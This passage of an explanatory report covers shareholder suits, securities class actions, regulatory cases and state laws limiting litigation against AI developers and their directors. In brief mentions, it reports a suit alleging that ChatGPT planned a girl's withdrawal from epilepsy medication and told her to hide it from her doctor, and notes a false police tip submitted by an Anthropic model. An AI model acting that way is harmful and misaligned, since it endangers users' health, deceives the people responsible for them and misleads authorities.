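The lawyers also seem to have reused their text. The Adobe complaint accuses Adobe of overpaying for "Apple common stock". The Apple complaint refers to 11 directors, the number on Adobe's board, but names only eight. Both say Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was in a case brought by music publishers, but that case was brought by authors over pirated books. The phrase "tidal wave of litigation" appears in both, and also in the Alphabet complaint, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing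 Red' AI Flags*.

The careless drafting suggests that the lawyers had little specific information about each board, though it does not make the allegations false. To get past the demand requirement, the shareholders need specific facts against six of Adobe's 11 directors and seven of Microsoft's 13.

The complaints repeatedly allege that directors "knew or should have known" about the pirated data. But a director who only should have known was careless, and an oversight claim requires bad faith. The lawyers cite public sources, such as company filings and press reports, for most of their allegations, whereas Boeing's shareholders had the board's own safety reports and still lost.

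Many of the alleged red flags are suits against other companies. Wissbroecker and Notis list seven, against developers including Meta, Anthropic and Salesforce. These suits resemble the warnings about the mortgage market in the Citigroup case, which did not show that anything was wrong inside the bank. Suits against the company itself are better evidence of a problem inside it. Authors sued Adobe in December 2025 and February 2026, and Microsoft has faced copyright suits since 2023.

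A June 2025 ruling in the authors' case against Anthropic may help the shareholders more. Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Directors who learned after the ruling that their company still held pirated books, and did nothing, would face serious legal risk. A shareholder would need board papers to prove that the directors knew and did not act.

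Swope and colleagues try to fill that gap with Microsoft's own proxy statements, which said that the board "maintains direct oversight over AI strategy risk". They argue that directors who oversaw the partnership with OpenAI must have known how the models were trained. This is a weak inference, since a board can oversee a $13 billion investment without hearing which datasets the engineers used. But it shows a risk of describing board oversight in public. Wenger found that 46% of S&P 100 companies described none, and their lawyers may now advise them against adding a description.

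Apple's directors may be more exposed than the others because Apple is a California corporation. According to Bottini and Wissbroecker, a California company's charter can't excuse directors who recklessly disregard a risk of serious injury to the company, or whose inattention amounts to abdicating their duty. A Delaware charter can excuse recklessness and inattention that fall short of bad faith. A shareholder who could show only extreme inattention by Apple's directors might therefore still have a claim for damages.

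The claimed losses look inflated. Shareholders argue that the companies hid their legal problems, which kept the share price too high, and then overpaid when they bought back their own stock. On that theory, the loss would be only the overpayment. If hiding copyright problems had raised Adobe's share price by 10%, the company would have lost about $230 million on its $2.5 billion of buybacks.

Wissbroecker and Notis also link a fall of about $90 in Adobe's share price to the copyright suits. Adobe has roughly 400 million shares, so its market value fell by about $36 billion, or 24 times what Anthropic paid to settle. Other causes probably explain most of the decline. The same complaint attributes Narayen's departure to a failed AI strategy, which is a business problem rather than a legal one.

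The shareholders also want the companies to change how they oversee AI. The plaintiff in the Microsoft suit wants a board-level system for reporting on copyright infringement, which would make it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told. A promise to make such changes can be worth less than it sounds. In an earlier derivative suit over antitrust violations, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million on compliance. The judge noted that this was total rather than additional spending, and asked how much the company had already planned to spend (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025)).

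### Why copyright and voice data came first

All four are follow-on suits, meaning they rest on earlier litigation or penalties against the company. According to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, the new development is that suits over AI and intellectual property are leading to claims against directors. The blog calls this an example of how "everything sooner or later becomes a D&O claim". Suing directors can bring the dispute within directors' liability insurance, which would not normally cover copyright infringement.

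A shareholder's lawyer can avoid much of the work by following an earlier suit. The authors and musicians who sued have already identified the law the company allegedly broke, and its legal costs count as a loss. Anthropic's settlement shows how large that loss could become. The earlier suit also gives the lawyer a date by which directors had at least some reason to ask questions.

Copyright suits are unusually easy to repeat against other companies. Several developers used Books3, a collection of pirated books, and some of their researchers published papers naming the datasets they had used. Adobe's research described SlimLM's training data, and Apple published a paper about one of its language models. Lawyers could look up what was in the datasets without seeing internal documents, so companies that were open about their data were easier to sue.

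Voiceprints have a similar advantage, because the Illinois law specifies what a company must do before collecting them. A person can recover at least $1,000 without proving financial loss, so a company that used many thousands of voices could owe millions of dollars.

The law on copyright is less clear. If training on copyrighted works is mostly legal, directors who allowed it let the company break the law only where the copies were pirated. According to ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI*, Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks the early suits may be "feelers" to find out how courts will respond. She expects more suits if the financial harm from copyright violations becomes more obvious.

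These suits give directors a reason to ask where training data came from. They have much less effect on the safety of the finished system, because a chatbot trained entirely on licensed books can still give a patient dangerous advice.

### Suits over harm to users

Derivative suits that blame directors for injuries caused by a released AI system are much harder to find. The nearest examples concern other kinds of harm.

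Shareholders of UnitedHealth, which owns the largest US health insurer, amended their suit against its directors on August 7, 2026. They allege that the board ignored weak cybersecurity at a company UnitedHealth bought, which later suffered the largest US healthcare data breach on record. They also allege that UnitedHealth shut down an internal audit programme that had found problems in its Medicare billing. *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses* (Tozzi and Voreacos, 2026) reports that shareholder suits against the company include claims that it wrongly denied care, but the allegations it describes do not mention an AI system. Patients' families have separately sued UnitedHealth over software that they say it used to cut off care too early.

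An Oklahoma police pension fund sued Alphabet's leaders in September 2026 over privacy violations, including illegal tracking of children. The fund says location tracking and other privacy failures have cost Alphabet more than $2 billion in cases brought by state attorneys general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026). The D&O Diary describes a suit against Uber's directors that followed litigation over sexual assault and harassment. These cases show that shareholders' lawyers will sue over harm to customers once it becomes expensive for the company.

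Lawsuits over most AI products have not yet caused large losses for the companies that make them. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance software. The award was large for the families but less than 0.1% of Tesla's market value. Suits over chatbots are mostly at an early stage. In one, dated October 27, 2026, parents allege that ChatGPT planned their daughter's withdrawal from epilepsy medication and told her to hide it from her doctor. Even if the parents win, the case would not be a large loss for a company of OpenAI's size.

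The distinction between legal and business risk is a second obstacle, because selling a product that gives bad advice seldom breaks a specific prohibition. California's rules on companion chatbots come closer to such a prohibition, but they took effect only in January 2026.

A shareholder can bring a derivative suit only if they owned shares when the events happened, so a member of the public who bought Anthropic stock at its November listing could not bring one over the false police tip its model submitted in July.

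The D&O Diary expects suits over privacy, discrimination and injuries to produce similar claims against directors. Discrimination claims are probably the most likely to come early. Hiring software that rejects applicants because of their age breaks a well-known law and can affect thousands of people at once, and the company's records may show who knew about it. A claim over a chatbot that harmed one user in an unusual conversation would lack these features.

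### What investors claim in class actions

Class actions over AI are more common than derivative suits. Cornerstone Research counted seven of these class actions in 2023 and 15 in 2024. It counted 12 in the first half of 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026, when they made up about one in eight of all securities class actions.

In most of the lawsuits, a company made confident statements about its AI, then reported disappointing results or a delay, and its share price fell. Investors who bought at the higher price say the company already knew about the problem. When a company exaggerates what its technology does, the press calls it "AI washing."

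The class action filed against Microsoft on June 12, 2026 is typical. A pension fund alleges that the company overhyped Copilot and its AI developments while playing down concerns about its spending and its dealings with OpenAI (Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Investor Sues Over AI Spending, Copilot Struggles*, 2026). Microsoft then reported that a shortage of computing capacity had slowed growth in its cloud business. The shares kept falling as news reports described problems with Copilot and a loss of market share to competitors (The D&O Diary's *Microsoft Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit*, 2026). The fund's complaint is about disappointing sales and high costs, and the fund does not claim that Copilot hurt anyone.

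Some investors have sued over delays. Investors sued Apple in 2025 over late Siri features, and Alphabet over what it had told them about the launch date of its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. Such suits could work against safety. If a company announces a date and then holds a model back to fix a dangerous fault, its shares may fall and investors may sue. The company can avoid this by promising less, or by warning that safety testing could delay the release. But once executives have promised a date, the risk of a suit gives them another reason to meet it.

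To win, investors must show that a statement was false or misleading about something important, that the speaker knew this or was extremely reckless, and that the truth coming out caused their loss. Two cases show how much the outcome can depend on a statement's exact wording.

In *Lamontagne v. Tesla* (2024), investors said that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had exaggerated how safe the company's driver-assistance technology was and how soon its cars would drive themselves. A federal judge in California dismissed the case. She held that some of the statements were plans or predictions, which the law protects, and that the investors had not shown that Tesla or Musk knew other statements were false.

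Investors sued Upstart, a lending company that uses AI to decide who should get a loan. In 2023 a federal court in Ohio dismissed part of the case but let the rest proceed. The court treated vague praise for the model as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on, but it found that claims of a significant advantage over traditional credit scores were specific enough to be true or false.

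The difference between the two cases affects how companies talk about safety. An executive who says that a system made 40% fewer errors than a person in last month's tests is making a claim that investors can check. That claim is riskier to make than a prediction that the system will soon be safer than a person, but it is also far more useful to the public.

### What regulators have punished

Regulators can act without waiting for a share price to fall. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, announced its first cases over exaggerated AI claims. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data in an AI-driven investment process, but it had never built that process.

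In January 2025 the SEC took action against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders needed human help. The SEC did not fine the company, which was short of money.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, brought the case closest to safety. Evolv sold AI-powered scanners meant to detect weapons at the entrances to schools, hospitals and stadiums. The agency alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had made false claims about how well the scanners found weapons while ignoring harmless items. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing.

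Evolv settled by agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it did not have to make its scanners better at finding knives. A company in its position can comply by improving its product or by describing it more modestly, and the second is usually cheaper. An honest description can still protect people, because schools that know how often a scanner fails can decide to keep their guards.

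### Safer systems, honest statements or silence?

The best argument that these cases improve safety is that a company can't make a truthful claim about a system without examining it. If a developer wants to tell investors that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, someone has to test the model. The results may reach the board, and directors who ignore bad results face a greater risk of an oversight claim.

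The lawyers Eric Coleman, Donnie King and Reginald Janvier recommend in Law360 that companies make one person responsible for checking every public claim about AI against the latest internal technical assessment before anyone makes it. They also recommend that boards specify in writing which AI audit findings a committee must report to the full board. A company that did both would probably learn about more of its problems.

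The Boeing litigation also supports the argument that securities law can reach careless conduct that directors' duties do not, as long as the company has publicly claimed to be careful. The claims about Boeing's safety statements went ahead, while the oversight claim failed.

A company can also avoid these lawsuits by dropping its safety claims. Suppose a developer tells hospitals that it tests every model for 200 hours, but it tests for only 20. The full testing would cost $5 million a year. The developer can do the testing, admit to 20 hours or drop the claim, and any of these would satisfy securities law. If the claim brings in $12 million of business, the developer will do the testing, but if it brings in $2 million, the developer will drop the claim. Fear of a lawsuit therefore makes products safer mainly where customers or investors already pay for safety.

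US securities law makes it fairly safe for a developer to stop making safety claims. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, which means saying nothing about a subject. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A developer that never mentions safety testing therefore probably couldn't be liable for omitting a bad result, but one that describes its testing in detail could be.

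There is some evidence that companies do start telling shareholders less. In 2024 and 2025, Adobe told shareholders that it had trained Firefly, its image-generating models, only on licensed and public domain content. Wissbroecker and Notis point out that the 2026 proxy statement left this out. Bottini and Wissbroecker say that Apple did much the same, and both complaints call the omission a "tacit admission". There could be other explanations. Adobe's claim was also about Firefly, while the authors sued over SlimLM, though the Adobe complaint asserts that Firefly was trained on SlimLM's data.

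If courts accept such omissions as evidence, companies will find it harder to quietly drop claims they have made, but those that have never made any will have even less reason to start. Publishing datasets has already made some developers easier to sue, and publishing detailed safety results could do the same.

Companies can also protect themselves by warning about every possible risk. Anthropic has warned about existential risks, for example, so an investor would struggle to claim that it hid them. But investors can learn almost nothing from such a warning about whether a particular model is ready for release.

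Disclosure laws prevent companies from staying silent. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a false summary can bring a state penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer is publicly listed, investors can sue too. A 1% fall in the share price of a $2 trillion company wipes out $20 billion in market value. Only some of the investors could claim, and they would settle for a fraction of their losses, but the settlement could still be far larger than the state penalty. The threat of a lawsuit depends on the share price falling when the truth comes out, so it is weakest for risks that investors don't care about.

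## Can a company shut these suits out?

Since May 2025, a listed company incorporated in Texas has been able to stop nearly all its shareholders from bringing derivative suits. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has done that and has also barred its investors from bringing class actions. Delaware has made suits harder to prepare, but a shareholder with a single share can still bring a derivative suit there.

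### What Texas changed

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025) makes suits against directors harder at almost every stage. Under its statutory version of the business judgment rule, judges must presume that the directors and officers of a listed company acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and in obedience to the law. A claimant must rebut at least one of those presumptions and then prove a breach that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

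For directors, the Texas rule is fairly close to Delaware law, where the exculpation clause already removes damages for carelessness. Executives gain more protection from it. A Delaware company can still sue a chief executive whose gross negligence led to a disastrous AI release, but a listed Texas company cannot. A new owner or bankruptcy trustee of the Texas company probably can't sue either, because the rule bars the company's own claims as well as its shareholders'.

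The Texas list also leaves out bad faith, the basis of an oversight claim in Delaware. A Texas judge might treat deliberately ignoring a warning as intentional misconduct, but the wording is open to dispute. Directors who knowingly let their company break its own SB 53 safety framework could still be sued, since that is a knowing violation of law.

The act lets a listed company's charter or bylaws restrict derivative suits against its directors to shareholders who own a minimum stake, which can be as high as 3% of the company. Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach it. A board can usually adopt such a bylaw without shareholder approval, and Tesla (2025) disclosed that its bylaw took effect on May 15, the day after the governor signed the act.

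A company can also have its shareholders waive the right to a jury trial. Anyone who buys or keeps listed shares after the waiver counts as having agreed to it. Delaware shareholders lose little by this, because the Court of Chancery has no juries.

The limits on company records probably matter more. Shareholders of Texas companies can no longer inspect emails and text messages, except for a message that carries out a corporate action. A listed company can also refuse a request that it reasonably links to a derivative suit the shareholder has brought or is expected to bring, although the shareholder can ask a court to overrule the company. In Delaware, by contrast, lawyers normally inspect the records before deciding whether to sue.

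Two further provisions help the board once a dispute begins. A company can ask a judge to rule early on whether the directors reviewing a shareholder's complaint are independent, and the ruling stands unless new facts emerge. A shareholder whose suit produces only extra disclosure is no longer entitled to have the company pay the legal costs.

Nevada has protected directors and officers in a similar way for longer. Its statute excuses them from damages unless a breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. According to a bill analysis from the Texas Legislature, supporters of the Texas act saw Nevada as a competitor and complained that advisers steered companies towards Nevada's more developed corporate law.

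### The first test of the 3% rule

Vladimir Gusinsky owned at most 200 shares in Southwest Airlines when it stopped carrying checked bags for free, a change its executives had earlier estimated would cost about $300 million a year. In April 2025 he wrote to the board to demand action. On May 16, two days after the Texas act took effect, the board required shareholders to own at least 3% of the company's stock to bring a derivative suit. Gusinsky sued in July, and a federal judge in Texas upheld the law and dismissed the case in March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court upholds law allowing Texas companies to set minimum ownership requirement* (2026).

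Gusinsky argued that the directors had been disloyal in adopting the bylaw. The court answered that a claim of disloyalty to the company must be brought as a derivative suit, so he needed a 3% stake to bring that claim too. On this reasoning, directors who have already received a complaint can adopt a bylaw that blocks it, and smaller shareholders cannot challenge their motives.

The suit was weak because baggage fees are an ordinary business decision, but the ruling did not depend on that weakness. A shareholder with the same stake and proof of deliberate lawbreaking would have lost for the same reason. But the ruling is only one trial court's reading of a new law.

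### The SEC drops its objection to arbitration

The Texas threshold applies to derivative suits. Investors who say a company lied to them sue for their own losses, and the obstacle they face is arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court.

A company can't sell shares to the public until its registration takes effect, and it usually asks the SEC to bring that date forward so it can price them while market conditions hold. For decades SEC staff refused such requests from companies that required investors to arbitrate, an unwritten practice according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Reverses Prohibition on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*. In September 2025 the commissioners voted 3–1 to end the practice, as part of an effort to "make IPOs great again" (Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements*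 (2025)).

The SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers* (2025) sets out the legal reasoning. A 1925 federal law favours enforcing agreements to arbitrate, and the commissioners found nothing in the securities laws that clearly overrides it. They also relied on Supreme Court decisions that arbitration law applies even when individual arbitration leaves people with little financial reason to bring a claim. The same conclusion covers listed companies that want to change their bylaws.

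The commissioners did not decide whether any particular clause is enforceable. Since August 2025, Delaware has required any company that restricts where shareholders bring such claims to allow the claims in at least one Delaware court, which may rule out compulsory arbitration. Nobody yet knows whether the federal arbitration law overrides Delaware's rule.

### SpaceX's bylaws

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). When it went public in June 2026 it raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, the largest offering on record (Consumer Finance Monitor). Its bylaws combine the Texas act with the SEC's new policy:

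- **Derivative suits:** a shareholder or group must own 3% of the company.
- **Court:** shareholders must take disputes with the company, its directors or its controlling shareholder to the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial cases. This includes claims under federal securities law.
- **Juries:** shareholders waive them.
- **Class actions:** shareholders may not bring one in any court or in arbitration.
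- **Arbitration:** if a court finally rules that a dispute can't go to the Business Court, it goes to an arbitrator in Houston. When more than three similar claims arrive within three years, the later ones wait until the first is over.
- **Shareholder proposals:** anyone who wants a vote on, say, a report about AI safety must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and canvass holders of 67% of the votes.

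The stake needed to sue is 3% of SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation, or about $53 billion. That is roughly 393 million shares at the offer price of $135. SpaceX sold about 556 million shares in the offering, so its new public investors would have had to pool about 70% of the shares they bought. The dollar value of the required stake rises with the share price. It was about $89 billion at the June 16 peak of $225.64 reported by the National Law Review (2026).

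Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, holds more than 15 times the number of shares required to bring a derivative suit. A coalition of pension fund officials thought it "likely that only Mr. Musk himself" could qualify, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. That may be slightly too strong, because an early investor with a large stake might reach the 3% threshold, as might ten funds together with $5.3 billion of stock each or, in time, a large index-fund manager. But early investors tend to be close to the founder, and index-fund managers almost never bring derivative suits. At Anthropic, which stayed in Delaware, $2 million of stock is enough to sue over the directors' duty to the public.

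The class-action ban could matter even more, because claims about false statements are the most common kind of AI suit. Suppose SpaceX told investors that its chatbot, Grok, refused nearly all requests for help with weapons, while its own tests showed otherwise. When the truth comes out, the shares fall 5% from the offer price, wiping out about $88 billion. Someone with 100 shares has lost $675 and will not hire a lawyer. A pension fund with $1 billion invested has lost $50 million and might well sue alone. SpaceX would therefore face a few large claims, while a company without the ban would face one enormous claim on behalf of all the affected investors.

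Under federal law, only federal courts can hear the main type of securities fraud claim. SpaceX maintains that the Texas Business Court can hear such claims anyway. If a federal judge disagrees, the company's bylaws send the claim to arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* describes arbitration as the result SpaceX intended, reached through what looks like an ordinary choice-of-court provision.

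Much of this may not survive in court. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for the offering, warns investors that courts could refuse to enforce parts of the scheme. The few courts that have considered a ban on class actions outside arbitration have disagreed. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* said that shareholders would certainly challenge the bylaws, and that the company could end up with an impractical number of arbitrations. The rule that later claims must wait for the first looks like an attempt to prevent that. Until a court rules, the uncertainty probably discourages suits, since a lawyer paid only on success could spend years arguing about where to bring the case.

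### Delaware's reply

Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 on March 25, 2025, a few weeks before Texas acted. Many saw the bill as an effort to keep companies that were considering leaving because of recent court decisions, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

Half of the bill concerns deals in which a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. Most such deals are now protected from challenge if either an independent committee or a majority of the other shareholders approves them, whereas courts had previously required both (Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). This change has little bearing on the safety of AI products.

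The other half limits which records shareholders can inspect, and oversight suits depend on those records. Delaware courts had gradually extended inspection from board minutes to emails and texts, as Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) recounts. Shareholders can now inspect a fixed set of records, including board and committee minutes, materials given to the board in connection with its actions, and three years of financial statements. To see anything else, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2025). If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent (Kennedys' *Books and records disputes in Delaware will look a little different now*).

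The effect on an AI case would depend on where the evidence was kept. Boeing's shareholders built their second complaint on reports to board committees, most of which would probably still be available. A case like the one against eXp, in which the chief executive allegedly hid reports from the board, would be harder to start, because board papers seldom show that something was hidden. Claims against a head of AI safety would be harder to start for the same reason. A company might also argue that a test report the directors read and did nothing about was not connected with any board action. If a court agreed, shareholders would struggle to get that report, even though it would be their most important evidence.

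On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the bill's rules on conflicted deals as constitutional, including their application to earlier deals (Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026)). The case did not concern the bill's limits on records, so the court has yet to decide whether those are constitutional.

### Nuisance suits or the last private check?

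Defenders of these laws say most shareholder suits do shareholders little good. Gusinsky had filed more than 30 such suits before he sued Southwest, according to The Texas Lawbook. Most of the derivative settlements that Bulan and colleagues traced brought in no money beyond the lawyers' fees. Defenders also say directors who expect to be sued take too few risks.

In *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance*, the law professor Chatman (2026) sets out another defence, that SpaceX disclosed its terms and investors bought the shares anyway. According to this defence, a buyer who dislikes the bylaws can pay less or not buy. She thinks the strongest reply concerns index funds. Once a company joins a major index, the funds that track it have to buy its shares, and so do many pension schemes, whatever they think of the bylaws.

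Two New York comptrollers and California's largest public pension fund called SpaceX's package of terms "novel and extreme" in a letter before the offering. They object mainly to how the terms combine. Musk controls about 85% of the votes, and only holders of the class of stock he dominates can remove him as chief executive. Shareholders elsewhere who can't outvote a founder can at least sue him, but SpaceX's shareholders can do neither, so their only remaining option is to sell their shares.

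A 3% threshold blocks shareholders with smaller stakes regardless of the merit of their claims, though its defenders are right about many of the suits. When Boeing's shareholders won the right to proceed in 2021, 3% of the company was worth nearly $4 billion. A Texas-style bylaw would very probably have stopped the case, which ended in a $237.5 million settlement. Delaware's demand requirement has its faults, but courts applying it at least consider the evidence.

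The argument about risk-taking is even weaker here. The business judgment rule already protects directors who take lawful risks, and the suits that get past it mostly concern knowing lawbreaking. Texas still forbids directors to break the law knowingly, but its rules leave almost nobody able to sue over it at a company like SpaceX.

### What SpaceX still has to fear

Shareholders can still sue over their own losses, and the largest funds have enough money at stake to do so. The company can sue its directors for fraud or knowingly breaking the law, though a board that Musk controls is unlikely to. A bankruptcy trustee probably could sue them too, because the ownership threshold applies only to shareholders who sue on the company's behalf.

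The bylaws also bind only people inside the company. The SEC can still bring fraud cases, and California can enforce SB 53 against a developer whichever state it is incorporated in. Residents of a Mississippi suburb filed a proposed class action in June over noise from a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). People harmed by Grok could also sue, and the prospectus warns of claims and investigations over Grok's output.

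Those cases give the company a reason to be careful, and a large enough penalty would get the board's attention. But the company normally pays the penalty, so directors lose money only to the extent that it lowers the value of their own shares.

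## Who pays when directors settle?

Insurers usually pay when directors settle a shareholder suit. The largest test of an oversight claim so far concerned privacy at Meta, where shareholders sought about $8 billion from 11 current and former directors and executives. Insurers paid $190 million, and the settlement did not require the defendants to pay anything.

### What the company may pay

Companies usually pay their directors' lawyers' bills as they arrive, and in return the directors promise to repay the money if they turn out not to be entitled to it. This is part of indemnification, in which the company covers its directors' legal costs and liabilities.

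Whether the company may pay a settlement depends on whose claim it is. The Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023) gives a company a general power to indemnify directors, except in derivative suits, which are brought on the company's own behalf. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that the company may pay judgments, fines and settlements when outsiders sue. In a derivative suit, it may pay the directors' legal expenses but not the settlement or judgment.

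A company may not reimburse its directors for a settlement they pay to the company itself. If Meta's directors had paid Meta $190 million and Meta had reimbursed them, Meta would have gained nothing. But Delaware lets a company buy insurance for its directors against losses it may not reimburse, so they can still avoid paying.

### Side A, Side B and Side C

Directors' liability insurance at a listed company usually has three parts. Senior, Sharkey and Norton, in *The Rise of Shareholder Derivative Actions*, a paper for the insurance broker Gallagher, describe them as follows:

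- **Side A** pays for directors and officers when the company can't, won't or may not indemnify them.
- **Side B** reimburses the company when it does indemnify them.
- **Side C** covers the company's own losses from securities claims, such as a class action over misleading statements.

Side A normally pays from the first dollar. Under Sides B and C, the company first pays a fixed amount, called a retention, which can be several million dollars. Senior and colleagues mention a derivative suit that settled for governance changes and millions of dollars in lawyers' fees. The insurer paid nothing because the total was below the company's $5 million retention.

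Suppose an AI developer exaggerates its safety testing, a model fails badly and the shares fall. Investors bring a class action against the company and its chief executive, and another shareholder brings a derivative suit against the directors. The company pays the chief executive's lawyers and recovers most of the cost under Side B. Side C pays part of the class action settlement, and Side A covers the derivative settlement.

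The three types of coverage in a directors' and officers' insurance policy share one payout limit. If that limit is $50 million and the class action uses $45 million, only $5 million remains for the directors. Many companies therefore buy a separate Side A policy that the company's own losses can't use up.

### Why the fraud exclusion favours a settlement

Directors' liability insurance excludes fraud and deliberate lawbreaking, but usually only after a court has made a final ruling that they occurred. In *RSUI Indemnity Co. v. Murdock* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2021), the policy's exclusion required "a final and non-appealable adjudication" against the person claiming cover.

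In 2013, David Murdock, chief executive of the fruit company Dole, bought the 60% of its shares that he did not already own. After a nine-day trial, a Delaware judge found that he and another executive had committed fraud to lower the price, and awarded shareholders about $148 million. Murdock settled for the full amount before that ruling became final. Dole later settled a related class action for $74 million.

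One of Dole's insurers, RSUI, refused to pay. The Delaware Supreme Court made it pay its full $10 million, plus interest, because the finding of fraud had never become a final judgment. The court also rejected RSUI's argument that the law should not let anyone insure against their own fraud (Noreuil and Gill, 2021, *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Fraud Is Insurable Under D&O Policy*).

RSUI wanted the court to apply California law, under which an insurer is not liable for a wilful act. The court held that the law of the state of incorporation usually governs a directors' policy. A developer based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware can therefore probably insure its directors under Delaware's more generous rules.

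Insurance did not fully protect Murdock. The two settlements totaled about $222 million, while Dole's coverage up to and including RSUI's layer was $85 million. A controlling owner who cheats other shareholders in a deal can still lose a lot of his own money.

In an oversight case, the exclusion gives both sides a reason to settle before a verdict. Shareholders have to allege bad faith to get past the exculpation clause, and a final ruling that directors knowingly let the company break the law might end the directors' insurance cover. The company could not pay the damages for them either. If the directors settle first, the insurer normally pays. The shareholders' lawyers know that a complete victory could leave them collecting from the directors' personal savings instead of insurers.

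### Seven years of litigation at Meta

Facebook, as Meta was then called, accepted a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order on users' privacy in 2012. In 2018 it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The FTC investigated, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order.

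A shareholder sued in April 2018. Others went to court for the company's records first and received nearly 34,000 pages. Their combined complaint, filed in November 2021, made three main allegations:

1. Directors and executives had failed to make Facebook comply with the 2012 order.
2. The board had overpaid the FTC in 2019 to protect the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from personal liability.
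3. Zuckerberg and several others had sold shares using inside information.

In May 2023 the Court of Chancery dismissed the share-selling claim against everyone except Zuckerberg and let the other claims proceed. The defendants denied all the claims. According to Tom Hals of Reuters, they said the evidence would show robust operations to protect users' data and accused Cambridge Analytica of deceit.

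The trial began on July 16, 2025, and was the first ever held on an oversight claim, according to DLA Piper's *Settlement reached in Meta investors suit over privacy violations* (2025). Jeffrey Zients, the only director to testify, said the board had been willing to pay the FTC billions but would not accept any deal that held Zuckerberg personally responsible, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* (2025) reports. The directors thought Zuckerberg was essential to the business and had seen no sign that he was involved in the Cambridge Analytica problems.

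The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, another director, was due to testify the next day. That morning the two sides accepted a mediator's proposal, after four full days of mediation over the previous eight months had failed.

The terms became public in November 2025. Besides the $190 million, Meta agreed to changes that the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) summarises:

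- Managers must give a board committee a summary of all identified privacy issues every quarter, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously.
- Directors get their own code of conduct, which covers conflicts of interest and compliance with the law.
- Zuckerberg no longer decides whether a director has a conflict of interest.
- The chief legal officer must approve executives' plans for selling shares before any sale.

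The court approved the settlement on April 7, 2026, according to MLex's *Delaware court approves $190 million Facebook settlement with shareholders* (2026). The defendants admitted no wrongdoing.

### What each director paid

Shareholders estimated that the scandal had cost Meta $8 billion, including the FTC penalty, though some reports put the claim at $7 billion or more. The $190 million settlement was 2.4% of the higher figure, and less than the $237.5 million that Boeing's shareholders had obtained without a trial.

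The defendants' agreement, filed as the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025), says that they "shall cause the Insurers to" pay. If all 11 had shared the cost equally, the possible outcomes would have looked like this:

| Outcome | Total | Cost to each defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders win everything, no insurance | $8 billion | $727 million |
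| The same settlement, no insurance | $190 million | $17.3 million |
| The actual settlement | $190 million | $0 |

The first three terms in the formula for a director's expected cost had become certainties, since the company had suffered a huge loss, shareholders had sued and the suit had survived dismissal. S was $190 million, but f, the share that directors paid themselves, was zero, so the product was zero.

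Meta did not receive the full amount either. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of it ($57 million) plus up to $4.8 million in expenses, which would leave Meta with about $128 million. The agreement also preserved the defendants' right to claim their legal fees from Meta.

The directors' cost was low partly because of insurance, but also because the shareholders accepted $190 million in a case where they could have won $8 billion. They would hardly have done so if they had thought they had an even chance of winning that much. A one-in-42 chance of $8 billion is worth about $190 million, although the shareholders may also have expected a smaller award or doubted they could collect a larger one. No shareholder had ever won a claim that directors had failed completely at oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law*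 (2025). In the same article, the law professor Jill Fisch said she expected a settlement reached so late to be closely tied to what the parties thought they could prove.

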